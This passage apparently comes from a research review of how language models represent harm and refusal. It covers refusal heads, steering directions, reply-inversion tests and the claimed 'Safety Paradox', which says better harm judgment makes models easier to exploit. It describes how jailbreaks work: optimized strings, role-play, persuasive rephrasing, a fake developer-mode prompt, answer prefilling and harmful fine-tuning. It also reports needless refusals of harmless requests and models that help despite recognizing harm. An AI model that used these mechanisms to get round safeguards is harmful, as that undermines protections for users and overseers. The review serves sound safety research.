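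The detection heads have also had less scrutiny than the other parts. Chu and colleagues repeated their search on random samples of 80% of the prompt pairs and recovered mostly the same refusal heads and safety neurons, but they do not report the overlap for the detection heads.

Even if the heads do respond to harm, doubling their output need not improve the model's judgment. Suppose a model refuses whenever

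*s* + *c* > *T*

where *s* is the signal from the detection heads, *c* is everything else that favors or opposes refusal, and *T* is a threshold. If *c* is zero, doubling the signal gives 2*s* > *T*, which is the same as *s* > *T*/2. The model now refuses on half the evidence. It catches more harmful requests and rejects more harmless ones, but it is no better at telling them apart. Doubling *s* could still improve robustness when an attack makes *c* strongly negative, because the larger signal can outweigh the attack.

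Better judgment and greater caution should both reduce harmful help, but better judgment should also reduce needless refusals, while greater caution should increase them. Chu and colleagues gave the original and edited models 1,000 harmless prompts on borderline topics and counted refusals by searching the responses for typical refusal phrases. Refusals rose in five of the six models, from 31.6% to 48.3% in Mistral and by 6.5 to 9.8 percentage points in the other four. In LLaMA2, they fell from 69.4% to 64.2%.

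Chu and colleagues reply that the increases in needless refusals are modest compared with the gains in safety. They also point to the decrease in LLaMA2 and argue that the edit helps models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones instead of causing blanket refusal. The models do not refuse everything, but if they distinguished requests better, needless refusals should have fallen in more of them. The results for the other five models look more like a lower threshold for refusing. Since the edits also strengthened refusal heads, the extra refusals may not come from the detection heads at all.

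Stronger amplification can also make a model less safe. With the top 3% of refusal heads amplified by a factor of two, raising the factor on the detection heads from two to four cut Qwen3's safe answers under attack from 94% to 2%. At a factor of three, its accuracy on a general-knowledge test had already fallen from 73% to 43%. The most likely explanation is that strong amplification damages the model generally, so the method can test the effect of stronger detection only over a narrow range.

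### Training models to judge outcomes

Another way to test the view is to improve a model's judgment of harm. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) argues that jailbreaks and needless refusals have the same cause, which it calls consequence-blindness. Models react to how a request sounds and reason poorly about what would happen if they fulfilled it. They therefore help with dangerous requests phrased in innocent language and refuse safe ones phrased in alarming language. If this is right, teaching a model to think about outcomes should reduce both errors.

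Wu and colleagues built a benchmark of 600 requests in 150 groups of four. Each request joins a background sentence, which sounds innocent or suspicious, to a question whose answer would be either dangerous or safe. They measured two rates:

harmful help = P(helps with the dangerous question in an innocent setting | refuses it in a suspicious one)

needless refusal = P(refuses the safe question in a suspicious setting | answers it in an innocent one)

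Most of the 12 models tested did well at avoiding either harmful help or needless refusal, at the expense of the other. Llama 3 8B had a harmful help rate of 18% and a needless refusal rate of 65%. A version of Llama trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 had rates of 84% and 9%. Across all the models, harmful help ranged from 17% to 84% and needless refusal from 5% to 65%.

The benchmark treats the background to a request as mere wording, which is debatable because the background can also be evidence of what the user intends to do. Someone who asks how to pick a lock might be a trainee locksmith or might have announced a burglary. The benchmark counts a model that helps only the locksmith as consequence-blind, though many people would consider that good judgment. Harmfulness was also hard to score. Three human annotators agreed closely on it for only 61% of a sample of responses.

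Wu and colleagues first asked models to consider the real-world consequences of fulfilling a request before responding, and compared this with asking them to evaluate the request's safety. When harmful requests were presented persuasively, Qwen2.5 7B helped 72.8% of the time with no instruction, 35.0% with the safety instruction and 27.0% with the consequence instruction. The consequence instruction also caused fewer needless refusals than the safety instruction, but more than no instruction. Against attacks that use optimized strings of characters, it did slightly worse than the safety instruction in Qwen2.5 and slightly better in Mistral.

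The researchers then fine-tuned two models on 4,000 examples in which a larger model reasons about consequences before answering. For comparison, they trained other copies on general safety reasoning for the same prompts, and on those same safety answers with the reasoning removed. The results on their own benchmark, in percent, were:

| Training | Qwen2.5: harmful help | Qwen2.5: needless refusal | Mistral: harmful help | Mistral: needless refusal |
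|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 26.0 | 70.1 | 17.3 |
| Answers without reasoning | 14.8 | 68.8 | 8.7 | 74.2 |
| Safety reasoning | 19.5 | 55.0 | 24.6 | 52.9 |
| Consequence reasoning | 16.7 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 51.3 |

All three kinds of training greatly reduced help with harmful requests, including the one with no reasoning, so most of the reduction cannot be due to better reasoning about outcomes. Needless refusals at least doubled with all three. Training on consequence reasoning led to fewer of both errors than training on safety reasoning, as better judgment should, but the differences were only 1.6 to 4.6 points. Each rate is based on at most 150 cases, so differences of that size could easily be chance.

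Tests from other researchers also support the idea. In Mistral, consequence reasoning reduced compliance under the optimized-string attack to 33.3%, compared with 50.2% for safety reasoning, and the model also answered more harmless requests that contain alarming words (67.9% against 62.4%). Qwen2.5 showed little difference between the two kinds of reasoning on the same attack, but after training it answered more of the harmless requests than the untrained model did (70.6% against 65.6%) and gave much less harmful help. The theory predicts this pattern, which suggests that training can improve decisions about harmful and harmless requests at the same time. Since the trained models write out their reasoning before they answer, the benefit may come partly from writing down a verdict.

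Wu and colleagues also looked for information about outcomes inside Qwen2.5. They trained probes on requests whose wording and outcome agreed, then tested them on requests where the two conflicted. In the middle layers, the probes identified the dangerous outcomes almost perfectly, both before and after the extra training. Even before that training, the model seems to have encoded the difference between dangerous and safe outcomes, though its answers often failed to reflect it. This counts against the claim that models fail because they cannot recognize harmful consequences, and suggests that they often fail because of how they use what they have recognized.

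## The view that recognizing harm and refusing are separate processes

In Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5 often encoded the danger of a request and helped anyway. A model that does this might have only a weak link between judgment and refusal. Zhao and colleagues claim that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. They tested this claim on three chat models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

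### Where harmfulness and refusal appear

Before a chat model processes a request, software wraps it in a template. The template ends with the same few tokens for every request, which close the user's turn and open the model's. The activations at these tokens still differ between requests because they carry information from the preceding text. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template.

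They chose these positions because the closing template tokens affect refusal. When they deleted those tokens, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 and from 96% to 59% in Llama 3. The models had processed the whole request either way, so some of the refusal seems to form only at those tokens. But a prompt without them is unusual input, which might weaken refusal for other reasons.

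At each position and layer, the researchers separately averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. Harmfulness and refusal go together in these cases, but not when the model refuses a harmless request or accepts a harmful one. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy. The activations for this request should be closer to the average for accepted harmless requests if they reflect harmfulness, and closer to the average for refused harmful requests if they reflect refusal.

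The mistakes grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request and by refusal at the last token of the template, though in Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers. The researchers also checked the neighboring tokens, but both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in all three models only at the last token of the request.

Zhao and colleagues turn this into a score that they call the model's belief of harmfulness:

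harmfulness score = (1/*L*) × Σ [cos(*h*ₗ, harmful averageₗ) − cos(*h*ₗ, harmless averageₗ)]

Here *h*ₗ is the activation at the last token of the request in layer *l*, *L* is the number of layers, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A positive score means the request is, on average over the layers, closer to the typical harmful request than to the typical harmless one. The refusal score has the same form but uses the last token of the template and the averages for refused and accepted requests.

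In Llama 2, the two scores rose and fell together on requests that the model handled correctly. The harmfulness score was well below zero on harmless requests that the model refused, and it stayed positive on many harmful requests that the model accepted.

This evidence is weakened by the fact that the requests came from a few public collections. The harmless requests that a model refused came from the same collection as some of the requests used to compute the harmless average, and the harmful requests overlapped in a similar way. Requests from one collection may share a style, and activations at the last token could be especially sensitive to how a request ends. Shared style does not easily explain why the same wrongly handled requests changed groups at the template token, but it could make the activations appear to track harmfulness more closely than they do. A stronger test is to change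 the signal and see whether the model's verdict changes.

### The reply inversion test

When steering makes a model refuse a harmless request, as in the yoga example, it may have led the model to misjudge the request or only triggered a refusal. Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which these two explanations predict different answers. After each request, they added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model therefore has to label a request harmful with a word that usually opens a helpful answer, and harmless with a word typical of refusals.

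They computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request, from harmful and harmless requests, and a refusal direction at the last token of the template, from refused and accepted ones. If the first direction carries the judgment, adding it should produce "Certainly". If the second carries only the refusal, adding it should produce "No". The results in Qwen2 were:

| Request | Answer without steering | Effect of the harmfulness direction | Effect of the refusal direction |
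|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Adding it shifts answers to "Certainly" | Adding it leaves "No"; subtracting it tends to give "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtracting it shifts answers to "No" | Subtracting it leaves "Certainly" |

The evidence for the harmfulness direction is strong. Adding it makes the model call harmless requests harmful, and subtracting it does the reverse. In Llama 3, the same kind of steering makes the model refuse ordinary requests, so the direction can't simply favor agreeable words.

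The evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment of harm is weaker. The model already answers "No" to harmless requests, so adding the refusal direction has little room to change the answer. Subtracting it from a harmful request leaves the answer as "Certainly", but this may not mean that the judgment survived, because subtraction also favors "Certainly" on harmless requests, where it is the wrong answer. This push toward agreeable words could hide a real loss of judgment on harmful requests.

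Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to the whole input, because adding it to the earlier tokens alone had almost no effect. The two tests therefore differ in where the direction was added as well as in which direction was used. They report similar results for two other wordings of the question and for Llama 3. They had to reword the question for Llama 3 because small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request.

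Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed results. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of replies in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and initially 23% in Llama 3.1. When the researcher matched the strength of the steering and compared it with random directions, the harm direction reversed none of Llama 3.1's replies and pushed them toward "safe". The causal claim is therefore better supported in the Qwen models than in the Llama models.

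Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more across categories of harm than refusal directions do. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hateful and violent requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. In the inversion test, subtracting the harmfulness direction for hateful and violent requests from requests of that kind changed every answer to "No" at the best layer. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning changed only 32%, and subtracting the average over all categories changed 52%. A model with many specific judgments and one general way of refusing would produce this pattern, whether it kept judgment and refusal separate or used all of those judgments to trigger the same refusal.

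### What the steering results concede

Zhao and colleagues also steered the models on harmless requests without the added question. Adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer made Llama 3 refuse 94% of them, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did.

The Llama 3 result is what we would expect if judgment drives refusal. If judgment and refusal only shared a cause, making the model treat a request as harmful should not have made it refuse. Zhao and colleagues accept much of this. They suggest that models may base refusal on the harmfulness signal, but the signal alone is sometimes not enough.

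A model can represent harmfulness and refusal separately even if one triggers the other, just as a smoke detector can set off a separate sprinkler. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was about 0.1, which supports the claim that they are distinct but does not show whether one triggers the other. Chu and colleagues also describe detection and refusal as separate parts of one pathway, so the disagreement is about how often detection fails to trigger refusal.

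One of Kwon's results fits a working connection between recognizing harm and refusing better than it first appears to. Kwon studied an attack that supplies the opening words of the model's answer. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a monitor that read the harm signal caught every harmful request under this attack and raised no false alarms. Kwon then tried to restore refusal by adding the harm direction while the model answered. At the best settings, the model refused 71% to 83% of harmful requests, but also 40% to 50% of harmless ones. Kwon concludes that the direction induces refusal broadly. But adding the same vector to every request marks them all as harmful, so a model that based its refusals on that signal should refuse harmless requests too.

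*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* measures how much of the harm signal reaches refusal. The researcher swapped activations within 42 pairs of closely matched requests on which OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, should reach opposite moral verdicts. Swapping only the part along the harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect that a full swap had on refusal. Swapping 16 directions that carry moral content reproduced 24% of the effect on refusal and 66% of the effect on moral judgment. These results suggest that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to harm but depends mostly on other parts of the activations. With only 42 pairs, the difference between refusal and judgment is uncertain.

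In Llama 3.1, the same kind of swap gave nearly equal figures for refusal (85%) and judgment (79%). Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 reduced refusals from 25% to zero but hardly changed moral judgment. Removing it from Llama 3.1 lowered accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left accuracy at about 75%. So refusal seems fairly separate from moral judgment in OLMo-3 and entangled with it in Llama 3.1.

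Checkpoints released from throughout OLMo-3's training show that recognizing harm and refusing also develop at different stages. The directions that represent moral content had formed by the end of pretraining, and post-training changed them only moderately (a cosine similarity of 0.757 between before and after). The refusal direction was mostly new, with a similarity of 0.155 to its closest match in the pretrained model. OLMo-3 could therefore represent right and wrong before it learned to refuse, which helps explain how a model could lose one ability and keep the other.

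### What jailbreaks and fine-tuning change

Zhao and colleagues computed both scores for three kinds of successful jailbreak. Adding an optimized string of characters to the request, or placing the request inside a prepared scenario such as a role-play, generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Rephrasing the request persuasively sometimes pushed the harmfulness score below zero as well, so the models apparently represented some of these requests as harmless.

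Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness score as a detector, which they call Latent Guard. It flagged at least 91% of successful optimized-string attacks in each model, but only 42% to 75% of persuasive ones. Better judgment could plausibly help against persuasion. It would do much less against an attack that the model already recognizes as harmful, unless the improvement also strengthened the link between recognizing harm and refusing.

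These patterns come from one copy of each model, and another copy might behave differently. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 models with 1 billion parameters, which came from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They compared how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Two safety-trained copies of the same pretrained model had almost the same weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data also differed. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates against one model was also the most effective against another in only 27% of comparisons between runs on the same data. They measured refusal and not the harmfulness signal,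 but their results are a reason not to treat the behavior of three models as a fixed property of each kind of attack.

Fine-tuning can also remove refusal. Zhao and colleagues trained models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models then accepted harmful requests that were not in the training data, but their harmfulness scores on those requests hardly changed, even as the number of training examples grew. This looks like a clear case of models that still recognize harm but no longer refuse.

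However, the refusal direction also remained largely intact after fine-tuning. The researchers computed the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations on harmful requests it now accepted and on harmless ones, using the last token of the template. Adding this difference still made the model refuse harmless requests, though slightly less often when the fine-tuning had used more examples. Fine-tuning may have weakened the refusal signal on real requests or changed how later layers respond to it. The experiment shows that the internal judgment can remain after the model stops refusing, but it does not identify what made the model stop.

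### Explanations of single jailbreaks

An average over many attacks can hide differences between them. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, cite an earlier study in which models represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. But they argue that no single explanation is likely to fit every attack, and propose a method for explaining one successful jailbreak at a time.

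The method starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version of it that the model answers. It then looks for the fewest changes to the jailbreak's activations that bring the refusal back. Each change takes one feature at one token and sets it to the value it had in the refused request. For every possible change, the researchers calculate

estimated effect = (sensitivity of the model's first word to the feature) × (difference in the feature between the two prompts)

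The method applies the change with the largest estimated effect, recalculates and repeats. In Llama 3.1 8B, about six changes were enough on average to restore refusal, while two earlier methods generally failed to do so even after 20. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine changes, and only changes in the later layers worked reliably.

The location of the changes supports part of Zhao and colleagues' account. In Llama's early layers, the method mostly selected tokens in the request. In the middle layers, it increasingly selected the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues find refusal.

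Kumar and Ahuja's one detailed case fits less well with a strict separation between recognizing harm and refusing. They examined a request about acquiring illegal firearms that succeeded because the attacker told the model it was running in a special developer mode. Two changes in a middle layer restored refusal. One strengthened, at a template token, a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for computer code. The attack had apparently reduced information about harm at the place where refusal forms, so refusal did not fail independently of the model's judgment of harm. That information could still have been intact at the end of the request but failed to carry over to the template, as Chowdhury and colleagues found in role-play attacks.

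The case is only an illustration, and the features are hard to interpret. When Kumar and Ahuja repeated the analysis in an early layer, the last of five changes strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, and this restored the refusal. They think they probably misinterpreted that feature. They also rely mainly on a proxy for refusal, which is whether the answer's first token matches that of the original refusal, and they report cases where this proxy fails.

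### A separate mechanism for producing harmful answers

To help with a harmful request, a model must also be able to write the harmful answer. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this ability depends on the same weights as recognizing harm. The study used Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

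They first collected harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of each model. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much less probable those answers would become if they set the weight to zero:

estimated rise in loss = −*w* × (∂loss/∂*w*)

The loss is −log *P*(harmful answer | request), so a higher loss means a less probable answer. They selected the weights with the largest estimated effect, left out any that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the remaining selected weights to zero. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights.

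The edited models gave far less harmful help under a range of jailbreaks, yet they could still largely detect harmful requests, explain why they were harmful and refuse them. Damaging the weights behind refusal also left the models' ability to produce harmful answers intact. Fine-tuning on harmful examples restored most of the ability lost in the original edit, so that edit had evidently not erased the underlying knowledge. The researchers could not use the same method to separate factual knowledge from other abilities, so the method does not produce a separation for every target.

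Orgad and colleagues made models more robust to harmful requests while leaving their ability to recognize harm mostly unchanged. Safety judgments therefore can't be the only thing that determines robustness.

Part of the improvement came from the edited models refusing more requests overall, including some harmless questions about personal finance. They also tended to refuse when asked to detect or explain harm, so Orgad and colleagues had to write the opening of the answer for them to measure those abilities. But extra refusals can't explain all of the improvement, because when the researchers also disabled refusal, the models still gave much less harmful help and often produced incoherent text instead.

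Orgad and colleagues showed that a model can lose either the ability to refuse or the ability to produce harmful answers while keeping the other. This leaves open whether refusal depends on recognizing harm. They also describe the weights they removed as necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers, since a model that kept only those weights could not write anything.

### Models that identify a harm and help anyway

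If models can internally recognize harm without refusing, we should also see this in their responses. Bugaud's paired requests, one to analyze a harm and one to help commit it, show how much this varies by area. Five open models were tested on 20 scenarios in each of seven areas, giving 100 combinations of model and scenario per area. An automated judge scored the responses from 1 to 5. Bugaud counted a combination as a gap between knowledge and action if the model scored at least 4 for identifying the harm and at least 3 for harmful guidance. The table also gives the shares of all responses to requests for help that scored at least 3 and at least 4.

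| Area | Identified the harm and helped (%) | Help scored 3 or more (%) | Help scored 4 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 4 | 14.7 | 1.7 |
| Corruption | 13 | 21.7 | 3.3 |
| Environmental crime | 14 | 24.7 | 0.7 |
| Election manipulation | 14 | 25.0 | 9.3 |
| Labor exploitation | 39 | 49.7 | 5.7 |
| Scientific fraud | 53 | 69.7 | 21.7 |
| Surveillance | 79 | 85.7 | 56.7 |

The 4% for trafficking and the 79% for surveillance are shares of all the combinations, not of those in which the model identified the harm. The rate that matters most for the separation view is

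P(helped | identified) = P(identified and helped) / P(identified)

If models had identified only half of the trafficking harms, for example, they would have helped with 8% of the ones they identified. Both columns also rise in the same order, so the models' willingness to help in each area probably accounts for much of the spread.

Grading explains only part of the spread. Under the stricter threshold, the rate of help falls from 50% to 6% for labor exploitation and from 70% to 22% for scientific fraud. Most of the help in those two areas therefore scored exactly 3, and a stricter judge would have found a much smaller gap. Surveillance still stands out at 57%, and the difference between the highest and lowest areas shrinks only from 71 points to 56.

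Changing the threshold can't correct errors in the scores. The judge was Gemma 3, which was also one of the five models tested, and no person checked its scores. It used different instructions for each area, so a 3 for surveillance may not mean the same as a 3 for trafficking. A second model, Llama 3.3, agreed with Gemma 3 on 95% of 140 responses about whether the tested model had helped, but two language models can make the same mistakes.

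The requests about surveillance and scientific fraud also more often presented the task as engineering and claimed an official role for the user, while those about trafficking named the crime plainly. Within labor exploitation, models helped with none of the requests about exploiting migrants but with 84% of those about monitoring workers. Bugaud notes that the areas where models helped most also lack dedicated criminal laws and enforcement agencies. Models may have learned to refuse what developers clearly prohibit, and surveillance can be harmful without being prohibited. If so, a model that criticizes a surveillance system and then designs one may recognize the harm but decide whether to refuse by a narrower rule.

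The commercial models that Bugaud tested again helped most often with scientific fraud (16%) and surveillance (9%). None helped with trafficking, corruption or election manipulation.

Another possible explanation is that models recognize the harm and help anyway to please the user. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested part of this idea by reducing sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. They fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on sycophantic answers. In some copies, they switched on a sycophancy feature during training so that training would build less of the behavior into the weights. In the largest model, this reduced learned sycophancy by 62% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but refusals of direct harmful requests rose by only 2%. In the smallest, refusals fell. The method helped more when the user pressed the model to comply. Under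 that pressure, one version of the largest model refused 41% more often than after ordinary fine-tuning. Eagerness to please may explain some failures under pressure, but it doesn't seem to explain why models help when someone simply asks. The study did not measure whether the models recognized the harm, so it is unknown whether those that gave in to pressure had judged the requests harmful.

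## The view that better judgment creates a weakness

When a model recognizes harm and helps anyway, its judgment fails to protect it. Hoang and colleagues make a stronger claim, which they call the Safety Paradox. They argue that the more accurately a model judges harm, the more exposed it is to judgment-exploiting attacks, which use the model's own knowledge of what is harmful to obtain harmful help from it.

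West and Aydin (2024) proposed this view in *The AI Alignment Paradox* before there was evidence for it. They argued that a model has to learn what is bad in order to avoid it, and that the more cleanly it separates good from bad, the easier it is for an adversary to swap the two. For example, an accurate steering vector can push a model in either direction. They illustrated the argument but did not test it.

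Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had already given a mathematical version. They treat a model *P* as a mixture of an ill-behaved part *P*₋ and a well-behaved part *P*₊:

*P* = *α* *P*₋ + (1 − *α*) *P*₊

In a well-aligned model, *α* is tiny. A second quantity, *β*, measures how easily the two parts can be told apart from the text they produce. Wolf and colleagues prove that if *α* is above zero and the parts are distinguishable, some prompt will bring out the bad behavior. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

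length = (1/*β*) × (log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)

Here *ε* is how far the model's behavior may differ from that of the ill-behaved part. Lowering *α* makes the necessary prompt longer, while raising *β* makes it shorter. Safety training might both lower *α* and raise *β*. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B, *β* was about five times as large in the safety-trained model as in the pretrained one. To keep the prompt length the same, the sum of logarithms would also have to grow fivefold. Wolf and colleagues conjectured that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but easier to bring out, but they left the question open.

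### The correlation across 30 models

Hoang and colleagues looked for the paradox in 30 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. They compared each model's accuracy on their 596 test queries with the attack's success rate on 520 harmful requests. An automated classifier scored the answers. It agreed with the majority of human labelers on 92% of a separate set of 404 responses.

The models that judged better tended to be more vulnerable. The Pearson correlation between judgment and vulnerability, which measures how closely their relationship follows a straight line, was 0.80, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, was 0.78. With a different set of harmful requests, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.81, so the result does not depend on one benchmark.

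The Llama 2 models, the two smallest Llama 3.2 models and the smallest Qwen3 model judged fewer than 65% of the queries correctly, and the attack almost never worked on them. Recent models from the Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 families often exceeded 85% accuracy and gave harmful help more than 80% of the time.

Hoang and colleagues found a similar trend in commercial models. The attack's success rate rose from 78.7% on GPT-4o to 99.0% on GPT-5 Chat, and from 78.3% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 93.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The success rate of the strongest conventional attack they tried fell from 94.4% to 57.7% between the two GPT models and from 94.0% to 30.4% between the two Claude models. Resistance to conventional attacks evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to this one. But they do not report how accurately these commercial models judge harm, so the comparison cannot show that better judgment made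 the newer models more vulnerable to this attack.

Even among the open models, there are large exceptions. Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen3 1.7B judged almost equally well (66.5% and 66.6%), but the attack succeeded 82.8% of the time on the first and 52.3% on the second. Falcon3 7B judged better than both, at 74.3%, and the attack succeeded only 19.6% of the time.

### Other explanations for the correlation

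The most obvious alternative explanation is general ability. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. Judging harm seems to draw on the same ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined a dozen benchmarks into one capability score and compared it with various safety scores. Across chat models, the capability score had a correlation of 0.82 with scores on a test of recognizing everyday moral considerations. Scores for how models behave did not follow this pattern, and more capable models were more sycophantic.

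Greater ability would also have to make a model more vulnerable to the attack. This is plausible, because the smallest models may resist the attack simply by not understanding the request.

The effect of ability varies across other attacks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues used language models to attack other language models in more than 600 pairings. More capable targets were generally harder to break, especially when they were more capable than the attacker. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), models with more general knowledge gave less help with direct harmful requests, but larger models were more vulnerable to one attack that manipulates meaning. Greater ability could therefore make a model more vulnerable to an attack that exploits its judgment, even though it makes the model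 less vulnerable to many others.

A rough calculation shows how much ability might explain. If it were the only link between judgment and vulnerability, their correlation would be

*r*(judgment, vulnerability) = *r*(judgment, ability) × *r*(ability, vulnerability)

With Ren and colleagues' figure of 0.82 for the first term, ability would need a correlation of 0.98 with vulnerability to produce the observed 0.80. That is implausibly high, so ability as measured this way probably isn't the whole explanation, though it could still be a large part of it. If ability correlated at 0.7 with both measures, it would by itself produce a correlation of 0.49 between them, and adjusting for it would reduce the observed 0.80 to about 0.61. These figures are only a guide, since the moral test is not the one Hoang and colleagues used.

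Hoang and colleagues do not adjust for general ability. The closest analysis that does is *Safety, or Just Capability?* by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026). They had models judge whether records of AI agents' actions were unsafe, and measured general ability with two knowledge tests. The models' accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with one test and 0.49 with the other. After they adjusted for both tests, accuracy correlated at −0.20 with safety under three well-known jailbreaks.

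The negative sign means that better judges were slightly less safe, as the paradox predicts, but with only 20 models a correlation this small could easily be chance. The three jailbreaks also weren't designed to exploit judgment, so the result doesn't test the paradox directly. Still, it gives no sign that better judgment protects models against ordinary jailbreaks after accounting for ability.

A model's strictness could also affect both measures. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analyzed the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that refused more harmful requests on two of the main benchmarks tended to answer fewer harmless ones (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). A strict model might call many harmless queries harmful, which lowers its accuracy, and also refuse crafted requests. Poor judgment and resistance to the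 attack would then appear together even if the first did not cause the second. Llama 2 may be such a model, since it refused most of the borderline harmless prompts in Chu and colleagues' tests.

Panfilov and colleagues give another reason to treat Llama 2 as a special case. All three of its sizes, along with Llama 3 8B, resisted attacks much better than expected from their general ability, but later Llama models did not. The researchers attribute this extra resistance to heavy safety tuning. Several of the points in the low corner of Hoang and colleagues' plot could therefore reflect how one developer trained one generation of models.

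Models from the same family share data and training methods, so 30 models provide less evidence than 30 independent cases would. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 would run from about 0.62 to 0.90. Hoang and colleagues name five families. If the models provided only as much evidence as five independent cases, the interval would run from −0.28 to 0.99. The correct interval is probably wider than the first and narrower than the second.

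Wang and colleagues show how much this can matter. They found a correlation of 0.72 between two measures of harmful compliance in 19 models, but when they resampled developers instead of individual models, the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. In their first seven models, those that were better at recognizing safe records were worse at avoiding harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but across 18 models the correlation was only 0.02. Hoang and colleagues' correlation is stronger and comes from a larger sample, so it is less likely to disappear as more models are added. It would be more convincing if it also held within each family, among models of similar size and age. Hoang and colleagues also retrained four models to change their judgment, a more direct way to separate judgment from ability.

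### The argument from Bayes' theorem

Hoang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why better judgment should make the attack work better. Suppose a model writes many answers to one harmful request and then judges each answer. Let *p* be the share of answers that are harmful, which is the model's base compliance. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful answers that the model flags as unsafe, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of other answers that it flags. Their ratio measures how informative a flag is:

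*J* = TPR / FPR

Bayes' theorem gives the probability *B* that a flagged answer is harmful:

*B* = (TPR × *p*) / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

The probability that a flagged answer is not harmful, 1 − *B*, has the same denominator, with FPR × (1 − *p*) on top. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator:

*B* / (1 − *B*) = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × *J*

The odds that a flagged answer is harmful are the base odds times *J*. Hoang and colleagues treat *B* as the attack's success rate. With *p* fixed, a higher *J* always raises *B*, and *B* approaches 1 as *J* grows without limit. They conclude that an ideally aligned model, which distinguishes harm perfectly, would be maximally exploitable.

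The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on keeping *p* fixed. Safety training is meant to lower *p*, as Hoang and colleagues themselves say, so its overall effect depends on whether the base odds fall faster than *J* rises. In this invented example, a model writes 1,000 answers before safety training and 1,000 after it:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Base compliance | 10% | 1% |
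| Harmful answers flagged | 80 of 100 | 8 of 10 |
| Other answers flagged | 180 of 900 | 49.5 of 990 |
| *J* | 4 | 16 |
| Chance that a flagged answer is harmful | 31% | 14% |

The model's flags are now four times as informative, but the attack's predicted success rate has fallen by more than half. *J* would have to rise to 44 to keep that rate at 31%. An ideally aligned model would never give harmful help, so its *p* would be zero, and the formula would give a success rate of zero for any finite *J*. Under the formula, safety training can therefore produce the paradox but does not have to.

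The argument also assumes that a model under attack writes answers as if it were sampling from the ones it would flag. Bayes' theorem describes the result of sorting a model's ordinary answers by its verdicts. Experiments are needed to show whether a model can do the equivalent while it writes, and whether it will do so instead of refusing.

### Checking the formula against the measurements

Hoang and colleagues do not report *J*, but their figures for four models allow a rough check. The last three columns of the table are calculated from those figures and do not appear in their paper. The required *J* is the value that would turn the measured base compliance into the measured attack success. The estimated *J* assumes that a model makes both kinds of error equally often, so that *J* = accuracy / (1 − accuracy).

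| Model | Accuracy (%) | Base compliance (%) | Attack success (%) | Required *J* | Estimated *J* | Predicted attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 2.9 | 81.1 | 144 | 3.9 | 10 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 66.6 | 2.3 | 52.3 | 47 | 2.0 | 4 |
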